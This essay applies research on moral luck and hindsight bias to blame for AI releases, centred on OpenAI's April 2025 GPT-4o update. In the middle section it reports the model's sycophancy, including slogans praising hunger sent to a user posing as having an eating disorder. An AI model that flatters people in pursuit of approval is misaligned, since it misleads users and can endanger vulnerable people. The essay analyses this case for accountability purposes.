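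Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) questioned whether people think luck matters. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, the vast majority judged the two equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. Their judgements about punishment depended more on the outcome. When each participant judged only one of the two people, the outcome affected all the judgements, including those of wrongness. Kneer and Machery traced most of this effect to perceived probability. Participants who read about the bad outcome thought it had been more likely from the start, and so thought the person more negligent.

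### What blame ought to track

No experiment can show that Alder's directors deserve no more blame than Birch's. The fact that people blame the unlucky more doesn't make them right to do so. But philosophers who think that outcomes change blame usually rely on the intuition that they do, and experiments can weaken that argument. The intuition is weaker evidence if it disappears once people compare the two cases, or if it depends on a mistake about how likely the harm was.

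Hartman could answer that people who see both cases at once may just want to look consistent, and the side-by-side method doesn't rule this out. He would have more trouble explaining why Baron and Hershey's participants rejected a standard that their own ratings followed. But their experiment was about the quality of decisions, and someone could agree that good thinking doesn't depend on results while holding that blame does. Cushman's separation of wrongness from blame gives this position some support as a description of how people think. The hazelnut case is a reason not to treat everything in that description as a guide to what people deserve.

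An outcome can also be good evidence of carelessness. Suppose that half of all firms are careless, that careless firms' releases cause serious harm 10 per cent of the time, and that careful firms' releases do so 1 per cent of the time. If a release has caused serious harm, the probability that the firm was careless rises from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.055), so an outsider who knows nothing else should ask to see the test records. If the release caused no harm, the probability falls only to about 48 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.945), so a harmless outcome is very weak evidence that the firm was careful.

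Once the outsider has read the records, she can learn much less from the outcome. She already knows that Alder and Birch skipped the same tests, and the death doesn't mean that Alder skipped more of them than Birch did.

### Banks, lost files and blame that moves

Two studies from 2026 examined how people assign blame when AI is involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American participants online and told them about an AI that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had failed to run adequate tests that could have revealed the problem. Carro and Lagnado analysed answers from 159 people, who rated the developer on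 scales from 0 to 100.

| | Developer ignored its test results | Developer did not test enough |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| How far the developer could foresee the harm | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Blame for the user | 87.5 | 36.4 |

The difference in the developer's blame was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because participants thought that the developer who had seen the results could foresee much more, and many philosophers and most criminal codes treat knowingly taking a risk as worse than failing to notice it. But the versions also differed in what the user did. In the first, a malicious user told the AI to rob the bank, while in the second, the user asked it only to make money quickly and then went shopping. Participants may have blamed the first developer less because the user was obviously malicious. The study therefore doesn't show that people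 consider ignoring a test's results no worse than skipping the test. It also can't show how much the harm mattered, since the AI robbed the bank in both versions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's files. Each juror divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the jurors who passed a comprehension check, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

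In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of the jurors first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it in proportion to the other shares, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third raised the victim to 25 per cent and the user to 45, and reduced the company to 30. If the company should take over the AI's whole share, some of the blame went to the wrong party in 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. If dividing it in proportion is fair, the figure is 27 per cent.

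The lower figure is more informative. The shares had to add up to 100, so another share had to rise when the AI's disappeared. But the third juror more than doubled the victim's share without learning anything new about what the victim had done. All the cases involved harm, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of outcomes either, though it suggests that people who feel a harm must be somebody's fault may blame whoever is left.

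Later in the experiment, some jurors learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect the damages paid. Few changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold, but one raised the company's fault from 10 per cent to 51, exactly enough to make it liable for all the damages it could owe. The juror justified this by assuming that the company had told the user the manuscript would be safe, a detail that was not in the story. Critics who read about a disaster can fill gaps in the record in the same way.

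### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the model had started flattering users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and the chatbot responded with slogans praising hunger.

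OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to launch a model update. Before the launch, automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it wrote that the decision to launch had been "the wrong call."

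A company that says this after a public embarrassment may only mean that things went badly. To judge whether OpenAI's decision was a mistake at the time, one has to separate the information the company had on the Thursday from what it learned later.

| Fact | When OpenAI had it | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and the user trial went well. | Before the launch | Launching |
| Expert testers felt that something was off. | Before the launch | Waiting |
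| Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but no pre-launch test measured it. | Before the launch | Waiting |
| OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. | Before the launch | Testing for it |
| Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. | After the launch | Withdrawing the update |
| The model flattered people in everyday use. | After the launch | Withdrawing the update |

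Given the evidence available that Thursday, the decision was still a mistake, though not an outrageous one. The user trial couldn't settle the matter, because people tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would have passed it too. The testers' unease was vague, but it concerned something that no other test covered. Waiting would also have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and users can wait another week for a subtle improvement. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a week's delay does 1 unit of harm and sending everyone a sycophantic model does 50. A reliable test is then worth running whenever the chance of a problem is above 2 per cent. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it was able to withdraw the update quickly. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice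 could reach a great many of them.

How much anyone is to blame depends on whether managers were specifically warned about sycophancy, which is disputed. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag it. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did warn that the update was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway because users of that version came back more often. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Users received the same flattery under either account, but the blame differs. If OpenAI is right, it was negligent because it left a gap in its tests and gave too little weight to a vague warning. If the Times is right, the managers knew about the specific danger and accepted it to increase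 engagement, which is closer to recklessness.

Some of the evidence looks stronger now than it did before the release. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints the start of the Times article, says that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The emails look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what followed, but in March they were odd letters to a company with hundreds of millions of users. They gave OpenAI a reason to check how the model treated such people, but OpenAI couldn't have predicted from them what the April update would do.

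The outcome gave OpenAI further duties, though it doesn't make the decision to release the update any worse. OpenAI had to withdraw the update, tell users what had happened and keep it from happening again. It withdrew the update within days, published two explanations within a week or so, and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It may owe more to people who acted on the flattery, if anyone can identify them.

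The outcome also has to result from the decision being judged. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, blames ChatGPT for his death and is suing OpenAI. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his death can't count against the decision to launch it, though it may bear on earlier decisions.

### Judging a release after the fact

Telling oneself to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough, since Kamin and Rachlinski's instructions made no difference. A better method is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. An inquiry into Alder could give reviewers the pre-launch records of ten releases, including Alder's and Birch's, without saying which went wrong. If the reviewers find no more fault with Alder's records than with Birch's, the inquiry should not find Alder's directors more to blame than Birch's.

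Hiding the outcome from reviewers won't work for a famous case, because they will recognize it. A critic can still look for a similar release that went well and ask whether she would have condemned it on the same evidence. Developers can help by writing down, before each launch, how likely they think the main dangers are and why they are going ahead. Reviewers can then use that record, rather than hindsight, to judge whether the company was careful. Such a record would also have shown what OpenAI's testers said in April 2025.

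### Dangerous releases that hurt nobody

Birch's quiet year is very weak evidence that the tests were unnecessary, though its directors will be tempted to treat it as proof. If each new version of a program has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten versions in a row will cause none. A company would need about 300 independent releases without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent. NASA's managers had far fewer safe flights than that to go on when they approved Challenger's final launch.

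If a release was wrong because of the danger it created, it remains wrong even if nobody is hurt, and the directors are as much to blame as they would have been after a death. They have no victim to compensate, but they ought to run the missing tests, fix what they find and tell the people they endangered, who may want to stop using the product. In American aviation, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, so that other crews can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone.

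A release that only looked dangerous is different. If new evidence shows that Birch's program could never have misdirected an ambulance, then nobody was in danger and Birch has no fault in the program to fix. But its directors didn't know this when they skipped a test, so the ambulance service has as much reason as before to doubt that they will run the next one.

OpenAI had released updates to GPT-4o's personality before the April 2025 one, and by its own account it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy then either. Those updates drew much less criticism. If testers had raised similar doubts about any of them, the decision to launch it deserves the same criticism as the decision to launch the April update, which OpenAI had to reverse.
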